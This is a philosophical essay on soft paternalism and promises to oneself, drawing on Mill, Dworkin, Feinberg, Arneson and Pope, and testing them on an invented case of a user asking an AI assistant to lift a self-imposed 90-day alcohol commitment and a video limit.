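# Soft paternalism and the release of people from their own commitments: when to check that a change of mind is voluntary

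## What is soft paternalism, and how does it apply to giving up a goal?

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Few people object when parents do this to small children, but doing it to competent adults is disputed. Soft paternalism is the view that others may stop a competent adult for that person's own good only if the choice is not voluntary and informed, or until they find out whether it is. Hard paternalists hold that others may sometimes override even a fully voluntary choice.

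Philosophers developed the distinction with seat belts, drugs, duels and suicide in mind. It also applies when people arrange to be held to a goal and later want to get out of it. For example, a smoker hands a friend his cigarettes, a gambler tells a casino to turn her away at the door, and a student sets an app to block her phone until the exam is over. A commitment is an arrangement like these, which a person makes now to keep their later self to a goal. The friend, the casino and the app are holders. A release is when a holder ends or suspends the commitment because the person asks. A release check is a brief question, pause or assessment between the request and the release.

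In an invented case, Dana asks an AI assistant to refuse, for 90 days, to help her buy alcohol. On day 40, at 23:40, she asks it to release her. Dana has also set herself a daily limit of 30 minutes for watching videos, and one evening she wants the assistant to lift it. The video limit is a useful comparison because much less is at stake, so a rule for release that sounds wise for the alcohol may sound absurd for the videos.

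### Mill's unsafe bridge

Discussions of soft paternalism usually start from a short passage in the fifth chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill holds that society may use force on a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not reason enough. He then imagines a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill says that a public officer or anyone else may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

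The permission is narrow. Where harm is only possible, Mill says, only the person himself can judge whether his motive is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not restrain him. Mill excepts children, the delirious, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". Others may do more than warn these people, but he does not say how far they may go or for how long.

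In *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, Ben Saunders reads Mill as allowing others to seize the man at the unsafe bridge just long enough to warn him, and stresses that this is still force rather than persuasion. Saunders's explanation is that the man has not consented to the fall, because he does not know that it is coming. He also applies Mill's clause about excitement to drunkenness, so that others may stop someone from getting a tattoo when he is too drunk to agree to it. C. L. Ten, in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* ("weak" is his word for soft), asks what follows if the man turns out to resent the rescue. Ten answers that the first seizure was still right, provided that nobody knew he would object, but that any further interference is wrong. A release check is similar, since the person's own answer is supposed to end it.

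### Paternalism, soft and hard

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism*, offers three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or omitting to do it, when:

- the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the person acts without the other's consent;
- the person acts only out of a belief that this will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote the other's interests, values or good.

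Whether Dana's case meets the second condition depends on which day counts, because she consented to the refusal on day 1 and withdrew her consent on day 40. Dworkin calls the interference condition the trickiest. He describes a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and leaves open whether she limits his liberty. It is similarly unclear whether an assistant limits Dana's liberty by declining to place an order, because she can phone a shop or walk to one. Still, it is hard to claim that the refusal doesn't interfere at all, since she chose the assistant as a holder expecting its refusal to make a difference.

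Dworkin changes Mill's bridge example to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. His walker speaks only Japanese, and nobody present can tell him about the damage. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows. If he does know, and wants to cross in order to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him go, but a hard paternalist may still stop him. Mill's officer seizes the man because he is confident of what the man wants, whereas Dworkin's soft paternalist holds him back because he is unsure. Dana's assistant is also unsure, so Dworkin's version fits Dana's case better.

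Grill (2012) notes in *Paternalism* that some authors, especially economists, call paternalism soft when the interference is mild. This usage fits nudges, the small changes in how options are presented that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended as "libertarian paternalism". For example, a cafeteria might put healthy food at eye level, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. Such an interference can be mild even when nobody doubts that the person's choice is voluntary. If an assistant had every reason to think Dana was clear-headed but listed "end my commitment" last on the menu to discourage that choice, its paternalism would be soft in the economists' sense and hard in the philosophers' sense.

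### From the criminal law to friends, firms and software

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave soft paternalism its standard form in *Harm to Self* (1986). On his account, the state may prevent conduct that harms no one but the person engaging in it only if the conduct falls well short of being voluntary, or if the state must intervene temporarily to find out whether it does. The test is whether the choice is truly the person's own, however unwise it may be. Feinberg imagines B, drunk and badly informed, agreeing to a dangerous proposal from A. Others may block the deal overnight, but if B agrees again the next morning, sober and informed, they have no further grounds to interfere.

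Feinberg thought "soft paternalism" was a poor name, because the view contradicts paternalism proper, and he counted Mill as an ally. Richard Arneson, in *Mill versus Paternalism*, instead reads Mill as banning paternalism absolutely, a ban that Feinberg's earlier formula severely qualifies. The disagreement matters little for Dana's case, because on either reading nobody may stop a sober and informed adult for her own good.

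Feinberg was writing about the state, however. His 1971 essay, *Legal Paternalism*, dealt with state coercion, and the 1986 book is the third volume of a work on the moral limits of the criminal law. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the book claims that the harm people do to themselves by a sufficiently voluntary choice is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. Dana's assistant does not threaten anyone with criminal punishment, so Feinberg's argument may not apply to it.

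There are good reasons to think soft paternalism applies to private individuals as well as the state. Mill let "any one else", not only a public officer, seize a person about to cross an unsafe bridge, and Dworkin recognises a broad paternalism that includes hospitals and private individuals. Feinberg writes that soft paternalism serves less to guide what the state should punish than to keep the law from treating certain public and private interferences as crimes, such as restraining an apparently demented person from suicide. His underlying idea, that a choice made in delirium or ignorance is not fully one's own, holds no matter who notices the delirium.

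But an act that should not be a crime may still be wrong, and much meddling that the law permits is insulting. The reasons for restraint also depend on who is interfering. Grill points out that the state commands supreme physical force and makes rules for large numbers of people without regard to their individual preferences. Ten observes on The Victorian Web that people can break away from their friends, and as a last resort call in the law against them, but cannot escape the state. So friends may have more latitude. Grill describes a friend who throws a hiker's cigarettes into a mountain stream, which few people would want a park ranger to do.

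Firms and their software fall somewhere between a friend and the state. A friend on the phone may hear that Dana has been drinking, but a company, much like a legislature, writes one rule for all its customers, and its program applies that rule to Dana. The company may also earn more from one outcome than from the other. Mill saw this problem in the drink trade. He thought the sellers' interest in promoting intemperance was "a real evil", enough to let the state demand guarantees from them that would otherwise infringe liberty. However, a program that merely declines to help has very little power over Dana, and she chose it herself, unlike a police force. Feinberg's question about whose choice it is applies to all these holders. His answer about how much they may do while they wait to find out is harder to apply to them, because he worked it out for an institution with courts and prisons.

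### Where the bridge fits Dana, and where it does not

Mill's bridge example fits some of what happens at 23:40. The interference is brief, the person's own view is meant to settle the matter, and Mill's clause about excitement might well apply to someone who is exhausted, upset or already drunk.

The most obvious difference between Dana and Mill's walker is that he lacks a fact, which a ten-second conversation would give him. Dana usually knows what alcohol does to her, how many days remain and why she chose 90. She might have started a medicine that reacts badly with drink, in which case she would need a warning as he does. Otherwise her choice is already informed, and the only question for soft paternalism is whether it is voluntary. A drink is also a risk rather than a certain harm, and for risks Mill allows only a warning unless the person is in no state to reflect. Anyone who wants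 the assistant to do more than warn Dana must therefore rely on her state of mind or on her own earlier request, which has no counterpart in Mill's example.

It is hard to tell from Dana's request alone whether she is giving in against a goal she still holds, which is a lapse, or no longer holds the goal or ranks it as she did, which is a change of mind. Grill warns against calling behaviour involuntary merely because its consequences are undesirable, and so imposing one's own standard of what is reasonable. A holder would make this mistake by taking Dana's wish for a drink as proof that she could not be thinking straight.

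Dana's earlier request makes a bigger difference, because the walker never asked for a guard. The classic comparison is Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them beforehand to ignore his pleas to be untied. Grill reports that writers on paternalism either do not count the sailors' refusal as paternalism or classify it separately as "self-paternalism". Feinberg allows that a weak-willed person can exercise autonomy by inviting coercion in advance, if others agree to cooperate. He also quotes a definition by Arneson under which holding people to a commitment against their present will is not paternalistic if the commitment *explicitly* overrides that will. Under that definition, acting against such a commitment for the person's own good can itself be paternalistic.

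Much then depends on what Dana meant. "Refuse for 90 days" could mean "refuse even if I beg" or "refuse until I tell you that I have reconsidered". There are also reasons to let her change her mind. Participants in medical research may withdraw at any time, whatever they signed. Mill doubted that any engagement outside money matters should leave "no liberty whatever of retractation". He added that people who have built plans on someone's word acquire a moral claim, but the assistant has no plans that depend on Dana's sobriety. Her original request gives it a good reason to pause and ask, but it is much less clear that the request gives it a reason to keep refusing. Grill calls it an open and difficult question when others may help people to restrain their future selves.

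The video limit helps separate these grounds. Dana asked for that guard too, but the videos would do her hardly any harm. Feinberg remarks that even a drunkard's choice of a ham sandwich deserves protection unless there is some reason to think it dangerous. So soft paternalism gives the assistant no ground for keeping the videos from her, however sleepy she is. The assistant's only possible ground is her own instruction. With the alcohol, the danger and the instruction both support the guard, so it is easy to attribute the force of one to the other.

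### Asking, delaying and refusing

A "check" on Dana's change of mind can be either a question or a test. If it is a question, the assistant might ask whether she has changed her mind about the 90 days or is having a bad night, and it releases her whatever she answers. Mill describes something similar in his remarks on the sale of poisons, where the law might require the seller to ask what the poison is for and to record the answer. His purpose was to deter murderers, so the passage does not justify protecting buyers from themselves. It is still a useful model, because the seller cannot turn a buyer away for giving a poor answer. If the holder may reject Dana's answer, the question becomes a test, and she is refused release if she fails it.

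Delaying means that the assistant will release Dana, but only in ten minutes, or tomorrow. The model is Feinberg's drunken bargainer, for whom a night's sleep does more than any question could. A delay spares the holder from judging the person's answer, but it also burdens the person. Mill wrote that taxes meant purely to make drink harder to obtain differ only in degree from prohibition, and Grill sees no clear line between burdening an option and preventing it. How much a delay burdens Dana depends on what she wants. Waiting until breakfast takes little from her if she wants to give up the 90 days for good, but it amounts to a refusal if she wants a drink tonight. With the videos, it always amounts to a refusal, because she asked for one evening, which is over by morning.

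Refusing to release Dana means holding her to her commitment until day 90, whatever she says. A soft paternalist can accept this only while there is real reason to think her choice isn't voluntary. Refusing her when she is sober and has thought it over is hard paternalism, unless what she said on day 1 amounts to a Ulysses contract, an instruction to follow her wish that day and ignore any later request for release. The argument that asking her a question does no harm doesn't justify making her wait until morning, let alone refusing her.

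The assistant's position raises two questions. The first is whether a brief check respects a competent adult who has said she wants to be released, and whether it matters that she once asked for the guard. The second is how voluntary her wish must be before the holder releases her, and whether the standard should be higher for the alcohol than for the videos.

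## How voluntary does a choice have to be?

Feinberg argues that how voluntary a choice has to be depends on how much harm it risks. In *Voluntariness and Assumptions of Risk*, the twentieth chapter of *Harm to Self*, he treats voluntariness as a matter of degree and looks for the point at which a choice is "voluntary enough" for others to leave it alone.

### From involuntary to perfectly voluntary

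Feinberg describes a spectrum of voluntariness that starts with involuntary acts (p. 104). Someone sent reeling by a blow has not chosen to move, and someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, mistaking it for salt, has not chosen what he meant to choose. The spectrum ends with perfectly voluntary choices, which a normal adult makes calmly, with full information and under no pressure. Feinberg thinks that most choices, and perhaps all, fall short of being perfectly voluntary, so he needs a threshold below that.

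Feinberg considers two standards from Aristotle and rejects both. Under one, an act is voluntary unless the person acted under compulsion or in ignorance of the circumstances. Aristotle read these exceptions so narrowly that infants, animals and men in a towering rage could all act voluntarily. He wanted to know whom to praise and blame, and a low standard may be enough for that. It is too low for deciding when to intervene, because a very drunk man who knows where he is would meet it.

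Aristotle's notion of deliberate choice is too strict a standard, since it requires time, information, a clear head and well-developed powers of reasoning. Feinberg used this standard in his 1971 essay. He gave it up, he explains on page 114, because few acts would ever meet it. Under it, others could very often stop dangerous choices, and soft paternalism would differ little in practice from hard paternalism. By the 1971 standard, the assistant could refuse Dana merely because she had made up her mind quickly.

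### Five groups of defects

On page 115 Feinberg lists everything that would have to be absent from a perfectly voluntary choice. The list has five groups:

1. Incompetence: the chooser is an animal or an infant, is insane or comatose, or has a severe intellectual disability.
2. Coercion or duress: the chooser picks the lesser of two evils, whether the greater one comes from a threat or from nature, or gives way to a coercive offer or to a hard bargainer in a stronger position.
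3. Subtler manipulation, such as subliminal or post-hypnotic suggestion.
4. Ignorance or mistaken belief, either about the facts or about what the options are likely to lead to.
5. Temporarily distorting circumstances: impulse, fatigue, agitation, a powerful passion or mood, alcohol and other mind-numbing drugs, pain, neurotic compulsion, or severe time pressure.

Feinberg does not want anyone to use this list as a test, because nearly every item has exceptions (pp. 116–117). Pain can distort a choice, but taking an aspirin for a headache is still voluntary. Anger does not undermine a decision to stop doing favours for someone who has wronged you. A little tiredness may even help by calming the nerves. Ignorance counts against a choice only if the person would have chosen differently with the facts, and a gambler who loses has not gambled involuntarily just because he expected to win.

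Suppose Dana asks to be released from both her alcohol commitment and her video limit, in the same state on the same night. Nothing suggests that she is incompetent. Nobody is coercing her unless someone is threatening her, and a friend who coaxes her to join in is not making a threat. Manipulation is closer to applying to the videos than to the alcohol, because the app's maker may have designed it to keep her watching. However, Feinberg's examples all involve influences that people cannot notice, and Dana probably knows what the app is for.

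Ignorance matters more for the alcohol than for the videos, about which Dana has little to be ignorant of except the time. With the alcohol, she may not know about the possible drug interaction. Feinberg also describes a subtler kind of ignorance (p. 121), in which someone knows of a risk with only "a dim cognitive awareness", without taking it to heart. After 40 days without a drink, Dana may remember her worst mornings this way.

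Both requests fall short of perfect voluntariness in nearly the same ways, because of temporarily distorting circumstances. At 23:40 she may well be tired, upset and acting on impulse. (The discussion of addiction below covers whether a strong craving is a compulsion.) If these shortfalls were enough to justify refusing her, the assistant could also refuse to let her order a pizza or answer her sister's message. The difference between the alcohol and the videos has to come from how voluntary each choice must be.

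### The sliding marker

Feinberg treats the threshold as movable along the scale and gives three rules of thumb for moving it (pp. 117–124).

The first rule is that the riskier the conduct, the more voluntary the choice must be. Risk here depends on both how serious the harm is and how likely it is, so a 20 per cent chance of serious injury calls for a lower standard of voluntariness than a 50 per cent chance. If B is about to put cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, A may tell him but has no right to stop him. If a very drunk man is about to plunge into an icy but shallow pond, thinking it warm, a warning is again enough. If the water is deep enough to drown him, someone should question him carefully before letting him go on.

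Feinberg adds on page 119 that nobody may raise the standard because they think the person's goal isn't worth the risk, since they would be replacing the person's judgement with their own. This restriction doesn't apply if the person doesn't know of a safer way to the same goal. Suppose Dana wants a drink because she can't sleep and believes nothing else will help. A holder may tell her what else might help. If she still prefers the drink, soft paternalism gives the holder no further reason to object, unless her preference is so bizarre that it suggests she has lost her reason.

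The second rule is that the harder the harm is to undo, the more voluntary the choice must be, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. The two rules can call for different standards. Death may do little harm to an old patient in terrible, incurable pain, so Feinberg would accept a less voluntary choice from that patient than from a depressed young person. But death is equally final for both, so he would always require some minimum degree of voluntariness. He also treats starting an addictive drug as practically irrevocable.

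The third rule is that the standard also has to fit any other special circumstances and the purpose. Courts already set different standards for wills and confessions. The main question is whether to judge the choice against normal life or the person's actual situation. Feinberg's example is a prisoner who has served nine years of a 50-year sentence. The authorities offer to cut the sentence to ten years if he takes part in a dangerous medical experiment for 12 months, and he agrees. Compared with normal life, serving the full sentence is so bad that the prospect presses on him almost like a gunman's threat. But his agreement is voluntary by the standard of prison life, provided that nobody has drugged, threatened or deceived him.

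Her choice to watch the videos is easily voluntary enough, since it carries almost no risk and she can put the limit back tomorrow. Being worn out is even a good reason to want to watch something silly, much as a headache is a good reason to take an aspirin.

How risky the alcohol is depends largely on facts about Dana. An evening's drinking at home is a modest risk for most adults, but a serious one for somebody who has nearly died from drinking before or is about to drive. It is also unclear which harms the holder should weigh. Ending the commitment is easy to reverse, since Dana can begin another 90 days in the morning, but a return to heavy drinking might not be. A holder who considers only tonight's drinking will set a lower standard of voluntariness than one who considers everything it might lead to, though the second must also allow for how unlikely some of those harms are.

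The rules therefore determine whether the required degree of voluntariness should go up or down, but not how high it should be. Feinberg admits on page 117 that it may sometimes be impossible, even in principle, to say that one act is more voluntary than another. Anyone writing a rule for an assistant would have to set the threshold themselves.

Feinberg gives another reason for checking, which does not depend on how grave the harm is. People rarely do certain things voluntarily, such as crossing a bridge that is about to collapse. He argues on page 124 that this kind of statistical knowledge justifies stepping in to find out whether a choice is voluntary, and checking more carefully, but does not by itself justify a higher standard of voluntariness. Suppose a company found that most customers who ask for release around midnight regret it the next morning. Feinberg would want to know how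 many of them were drunk, misinformed or overwhelmed by emotion when they asked. Their regret alone would not show this, since people also regret things they did voluntarily.

Feinberg is equally firm about how to check. He writes on page 125 that making a person prove he is calm, competent and free would be "a dubious compliment" to his autonomy. The people checking must look at the evidence themselves, including what the person tells them. On page 126 he adds that even a bad reason can help to show that a choice is voluntary, if it makes the choice intelligible. "I've had a horrible day" is such a reason for wanting a drink. However, Feinberg is discussing suspected psychosis there, and a drunk person can give intelligible reasons too.

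### Unreasonable choices and weakness of will

The rules only make sense if a choice can be foolish and still be voluntary. Feinberg argues that it can by separating irrational choices from unreasonable ones (pp. 106–113). An irrational choice comes from a gross failure of the mind, such as a delusion, and is not fully the person's own. An unreasonable choice is one that others think unwise. Feinberg finds it unreasonable to drive without a seat belt, or to keep smoking for pleasure, but says that thousands of rational people judge otherwise.

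His account of risk explains why outsiders should be cautious here. He says on page 102 that the reasonableness of a risk depends on five things: how likely the harm is, how serious it is, how likely the person is to reach the goal, how much the goal matters, and whether there is a safer way to reach it. Other people can often assess most of these as well as the person taking the risk can. But they may have no way of calculating how much it matters to someone to climb Everest, or to spend two years without income writing a novel.

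Feinberg doesn't treat all unreasonable choices alike. A careful person who gets a hangover because she lost count of her drinks has made a mistake, and her choice was less than fully voluntary. A man who openly prefers a short and exciting life to a long and dull one is acting voluntarily. Someone who misjudges which of her values matters most to her is also acting voluntarily, and Feinberg says on page 129 that the mistake is her own, if no coercion, distraction or false information caused it.

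Weakness of will means acting against one's own judgement of what is best while able to do otherwise. Feinberg's example is a smoker who lights another cigarette knowing that it is unreasonable. On page 109 Feinberg says only that the smoker's behaviour *seems* fully voluntary, though he adds that coercing him would infringe his autonomy. On page 112 he says that some weak-willed acts "may be" both voluntary and unreasonable. By page 137 he no longer hedges, writing that nobody is more voluntarily unreasonable than a person who admits to a weak will. He suggests that readers, before concluding that such failures are beyond anyone's control, should remember how often they have taken the convenient course when only laziness, habit or self-indulgence prevented a better one.

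It follows that many lapses are voluntary enough. Suppose Dana is sober and rested, and says that she still wants to finish the 90 days, that she will be sorry tomorrow, and that she wants a drink anyway. Unless the risk is very high, her choice passes Feinberg's test. Nor does every change of mind pass it. The two distinctions cross:

| | Voluntary enough | Not voluntary enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Lapse** | Sober and rested, Dana expects to regret the drink and wants it anyway. | She has been drinking at a friend's flat and wants to order more, though she still means to finish the 90 days. |
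| **Change of mind** | After a week's thought, she decides she would rather drink in moderation. | She misreads a blood test, concludes that her liver is in perfect health, and no longer sees any point in the 90 days. |

Soft paternalism lets a holder interfere with the choices in the right-hand column. It gives no reason to interfere in the top-left case, where Dana knowingly breaks a resolution. A holder who wants to stop her can rely only on her request on day 1, and the voluntariness test does not determine whether that request has authority over what she wants now.

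Feinberg also says, on page 113, that what matters is whether a choice expresses the person's settled values and preferences. This idea would separate lapses from changes of mind. Dana's lapse doesn't express her settled values, because she still wants to be someone who finishes the 90 days. If "voluntary" meant "true to one's settled values", no lapse would be voluntary and the holder could stop them all. But Feinberg treats the idea as a useful guide with exceptions, and on page 117 he asks what to say about a person who voluntarily chooses to act out of character.

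Whether a choice fits a person's settled preferences should not be the whole test of whether it is voluntary. Most people have a settled preference for eating better, sleeping earlier and spending less time on their phones, and act against it daily. If all those choices were nonvoluntary, others could constantly interfere in the name of what people really want, wherever there was a risk of some harm. Feinberg saw a version of this problem in C. Edwin Harris's argument that motorcyclists who ride without helmets show such poor discipline that their choice isn't fully voluntary. Feinberg replies on page 137 that lack of discipline is a flaw for which we blame people, and that showing a choice is not their own requires separate evidence of impairment.

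### Arneson on settled values

Arneson attacks this connection between voluntary choice and the person's true self in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Feinberg had called nonvoluntary choices "the genuine choices of no one at all", and so as foreign to a person as choices somebody else makes for him. Arneson finds this exaggerated. People sometimes voluntarily act against their settled values, and some people's settled values include a taste for acting on impulse. A man who decides in a second to race his car down a foggy road may be the sort of man he wants to be. He will resent anyone who stops him, even though his choice ranks low in voluntariness.

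Feinberg grants much of this, as his remarks on acting out of character show. He can also replace the claim that a drunk person's choice belongs to nobody with a more modest one. When people are drunk, exhausted or misinformed, there is a fair chance that they would choose differently once they had recovered or learned the facts. That is enough to justify a short pause, which will usually show whether they would, but not a long refusal. The case for a pause is weaker for people who live by impulse and like it, although someone who sets up a 90-day guard has given some evidence that she is not one of them.

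Arneson also objects that Feinberg gives the threshold too much importance. Two people might make almost identical choices with the same bad results, but if one choice falls just short of voluntary enough and the other just passes, on Feinberg's view others may stop the first person but must leave the second alone. Arneson thinks voluntary choice is a tool that often helps people to live well but sometimes doesn't, and that it is a mistake to make a fetish of it. If falling just short means Dana is asked one question, the threshold matters little, but if it means she is refused for 50 more days, Arneson's objection is strong.

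Arneson also raises an objection about fairness. Some people are good at choosing, through upbringing and luck, and others are bad at it. Soft paternalism protects bad choosers only from their less voluntary mistakes, and their voluntary mistakes tend to hurt them more than good choosers' mistakes do. He calls antipaternalism an ideology of the good choosers. A defender of Feinberg can reply that people may guard against their own bad choices by making commitments. That helps Dana, who knows that she chooses badly at night, but not people who choose just as badly and never think to make such a commitment.

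Arneson's hardest case is Tom, the "Pouting Young Adult". Tom has suffered a disappointment, perhaps one as slight as somebody else adopting a rabbit he wanted. He isn't ill or deceived, and he knows that he would get over it, but he wants to die. Arneson says that on Feinberg's principles, Tom has a right to kill himself and nobody may forcibly stop him. In practice, Feinberg's rules would make this verdict very hard to reach, because death calls for the strictest standard of voluntariness and Feinberg lists low mood as a distorting circumstance. A holder would be right to suspect that something else was wrong with Tom. But Arneson stipulates that nothing is, so Feinberg has to accept the conclusion or change his principle.

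Feinberg later changed his principle a little, a shift that the lawyer and philosopher Thaddeus Mason Pope traces in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2002). In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg gave a person's own good no weight against a voluntary choice. By the last volume of the series, in 1988, he allowed that it always has some weight, though rarely if ever enough to override the choice. This softer principle could perhaps save Tom, but it is unlikely to make a difference to a sober woman who wants a glass of wine.

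### Pope on stretching the word "soft"

In *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?* (2005), Pope disputes Feinberg's claim that nobody needs hard paternalism because soft paternalist reasons can justify every reasonable restriction. Pope argues that this seems to work only because Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard. In *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* (2004), he draws the line between soft and hard paternalism at whether people are acting substantially autonomously. He thinks that those who restrict people even when they are should admit that this is hard paternalism and defend it.

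Some passages in Feinberg's chapter do invite the charge. On pages 130 and 131 he describes a pedestrian who reads the warning sign on the bridge, hears a policeman repeat the warning, calls it a lie and starts to cross. Feinberg would still stop him, because the man hasn't chosen to fall. But the man is competent, and he has the information and rejects it, so many people would call stopping him hard paternalism, though perhaps justified. A company could use the same reasoning on Dana, by insisting that she can't really have understood the risks if she still wants the drink.

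The sliding marker faces the same charge. If greater harm calls for a more voluntary choice, then others may block some choices that they would have to respect if less were at stake, and the harm itself seems to justify blocking them. Feinberg replies on page 119 that the soft paternalist wants to prevent only harm that people have not truly chosen. This is convincing when the holder is uncertain whether the choice is voluntary. Mistakenly letting a drunk man into deep water is worse than mistakenly letting him into a pond, so it makes sense to look harder before concluding that he knows what he is doing. The reply is less convincing when the holder knows exactly how tired and upset Dana is, because extra caution can't then be a way to find out more. The holder is saying that a choice made in this state is good enough for videos but not for alcohol. That is either a judgement about how much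 clarity a serious decision takes or a mild form of hard paternalism.

Feinberg often refuses to stretch the word "nonvoluntary", and this is the best evidence of his good faith. He denies that riding without a helmet is typically nonvoluntary, although that claim would have given him an easy defence of helmet laws. He would let the state confront smokers with the medical facts, and perhaps tax cigarettes, but on page 134 he calls an outright ban the purest hard paternalism. Pope (2000), in *Balancing Public Health Against Individual Liberty*, would go further and limit smokers' liberty even when their decision to smoke is substantially autonomous.

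Pope's candour has the advantage of making the holder meet the seven conditions in his dissertation, which include strong evidence, a significant harm to prevent, a high chance of success and no less restrictive way of achieving the same end. To refuse the sober Dana under these conditions, a holder would have to show that her drinking was dangerous enough and that a question or a reminder would not be sufficient. A holder who says Dana isn't choosing voluntarily doesn't have to meet these conditions, so it matters that the claim is true.

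### Who decides what counts as impairment?

The last worry is that voluntariness is less neutral than it looks, and so is decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. In a note to his dissertation, Pope quotes Silver's (2002) remark that people who want to override someone's wishes can either deny that a competent person's wishes deserve respect or redefine "competency" so that the person no longer has it. Redefining sounds much more respectful but has the same effect.

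As a safeguard, Feinberg forbids circular reasoning (pp. 132–133). His example is Mr Roe, who asks a doctor for a drug to harm himself. The request is odd enough to justify suspicion, but nobody may conclude that Roe is ill because he wants this and then dismiss his wish because he is ill. Dismissing it requires separate evidence of illness, severe depression or some other impairment. If there is none, and no one else's interests are at stake, the state must let him proceed. In Dana's case, slurred speech would be separate evidence of impairment.

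This deals with the crudest abuse, but it doesn't settle which conditions belong on the list of distorting circumstances, and people's values affect that judgement. Feinberg himself leaves passion off the list when the decision is to have sex, and anger off when it is to stop helping someone who has behaved badly, because those feelings seem to him to belong in those decisions. One holder will treat loneliness as an ordinary reason for wanting a drink, and another will treat it as a disturbance of judgement. Holders can check for this by asking how they would treat a choice they approve of, with about the same risk, from a person in the same state. If the assistant would let Dana sign up for a weekend of rock climbing when she was equally tired and upset at 23:40, without asking whether she was in a fit state to decide, then her tiredness is probably not the real reason for questioning her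 about the drink.

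## Can people release themselves from promises they made to themselves?

Dana's tiredness is one possible reason to question her at 23:40, and a promise she made to herself could be another. Suppose that when she set up the commitment on day 1, she also promised herself 90 days without a drink. If that promise still binds her on day 40, the assistant has some reason to be slow to help her break it. But many philosophers have thought that a promise to oneself can't bind anyone, because the person who made it can cancel it at any time.

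### From Hobbes's sovereign to Singer

The objection runs as follows:

1. Whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it.
2. When Dana makes a promise to herself, she is both the maker and the receiver.
3. So Dana can release herself whenever she likes.
4. A promise doesn't bind someone who can release herself from it whenever she likes.
5. So Dana's promise to herself doesn't bind her.

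Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him was never subject to the law, because "he is free, that can be free when he will". Kant saw the same difficulty for duties to oneself in 1797, though he defended such duties. Marcus Singer's *On Duties to Oneself* (1959) contains the modern version of the argument. Singer argued that a duty to someone gives that person a right, that the holder of a right can give it up, and that nobody can release himself from an obligation, so nobody has duties to himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, Singer took "I promised myself" to be a figure of speech that expresses determination.

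On Singer's view, then, Dana's determination has weakened by day 40, but she has broken no promise. Singer's argument covers only what Dana owes herself, so the drink may still be foolish, and she may still owe it to someone else to stay sober. A promise to her sister, for example, would bind her until her sister released her, even though it would concern only what Dana drinks.

### Bound until released

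Critics of the objection have most recently attacked step 4. The philosopher G. A. Cohen answered Hobbes in 1996 that a sovereign who can repeal a law is still subject to it until he repeals it. Connie Rosati made the same point about promises to oneself in 2011, and Muñoz's *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* extends it to duties to oneself in general.

Muñoz also tests the logic of Hobbes's dictum. If ◊p means "p is permissible", the dictum becomes ◊◊p → ◊p, which means that whatever one may make permissible is already permissible. Muñoz offers a counterexample in which he may ask his neighbour Carol to lend him her bicycle, and may ride it if she agrees, but may not ride it without asking. Similarly, Dana may be free to release herself, and to drink once she has, without being free to drink now.

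However, Carol's agreement and the bicycle ride are separate events, and it is less clear what separates Dana's release from her drink. Muñoz thinks that deciding to do what a waivable duty to oneself forbids is itself consent, which waives the duty. He accepts that such a duty gives no reason to comply with it. He argues that a reason against doing something can't have force only if one doesn't do it. Dana's promise has force only until she decides to drink, so it can't count against that decision.

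This answers Singer, but it leaves Dana with a promise that she can't deliberately break and that gives her no reason to stay sober. In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab finds this unacceptable because people blame themselves for betraying themselves. In Schaab's example, Francis finishes his best painting, his contemptuous older brother ridicules it, and Francis destroys it to win his brother's approval, then blames himself. If his decision had cancelled any duty not to destroy the painting, it is hard to see what he could be blaming himself for. Likewise, if Dana's decision to drink released her from her promise, she could reproach herself in the morning only for imprudence. So anyone who thinks that her promise matters has to show that she can decide to drink without releasing herself from it.

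### Owing it to tomorrow's Dana

Paul Schofield tries to show this by looking at the person over time. On his account, people owe themselves a duty when they could legitimately demand something of themselves from a viewpoint they will occupy later. Only someone who occupies that viewpoint can waive the duty. At 23:40 Dana doesn't yet have the interests and feelings she will have when she wakes up with a hangover tomorrow morning, so she can't yet release herself.

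But Dana on day 40 has a viewpoint too. Schofield also holds that people owe it to themselves not to hamstring their future choices, in cases such as Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young socialist who arranges to stop his older self from funding conservative causes. Dana on day 1 restricted the choices of Dana on day 40. Dividing her into earlier and later viewpoints gives her one complaint against the drink and another against the guard, but doesn't show which is legitimate.

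Schofield's account also makes ordinary trade-offs look suspicious. In *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021), Yuliya Kanygina imagines an operation that would cause 100 units of pain now and prevent 600 units later, spread evenly over ten stretches of the patient's life. If the patient may only compare one stretch with another, the present has the biggest complaint, at 100 units against 60 for each later stretch. Yet having the operation is plainly reasonable. Dana's 90 days are a similar trade-off, with hard evenings now and a better life later. Schofield replies that he leaves open how much people may demand of themselves. Schaab points out that he would then have to explain why duties to one's later self are so much weaker than duties to other people, even though he models the first on the second.

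The account is too strict about release. If Dana owes the promise to her later self, she can't cancel it at 23:40, whatever her state of mind. Deciding to drink in moderation after a week's careful thought would no more release her than muttering "never mind". By the time she could validly release herself, she would already have drunk the wine or gone without it.

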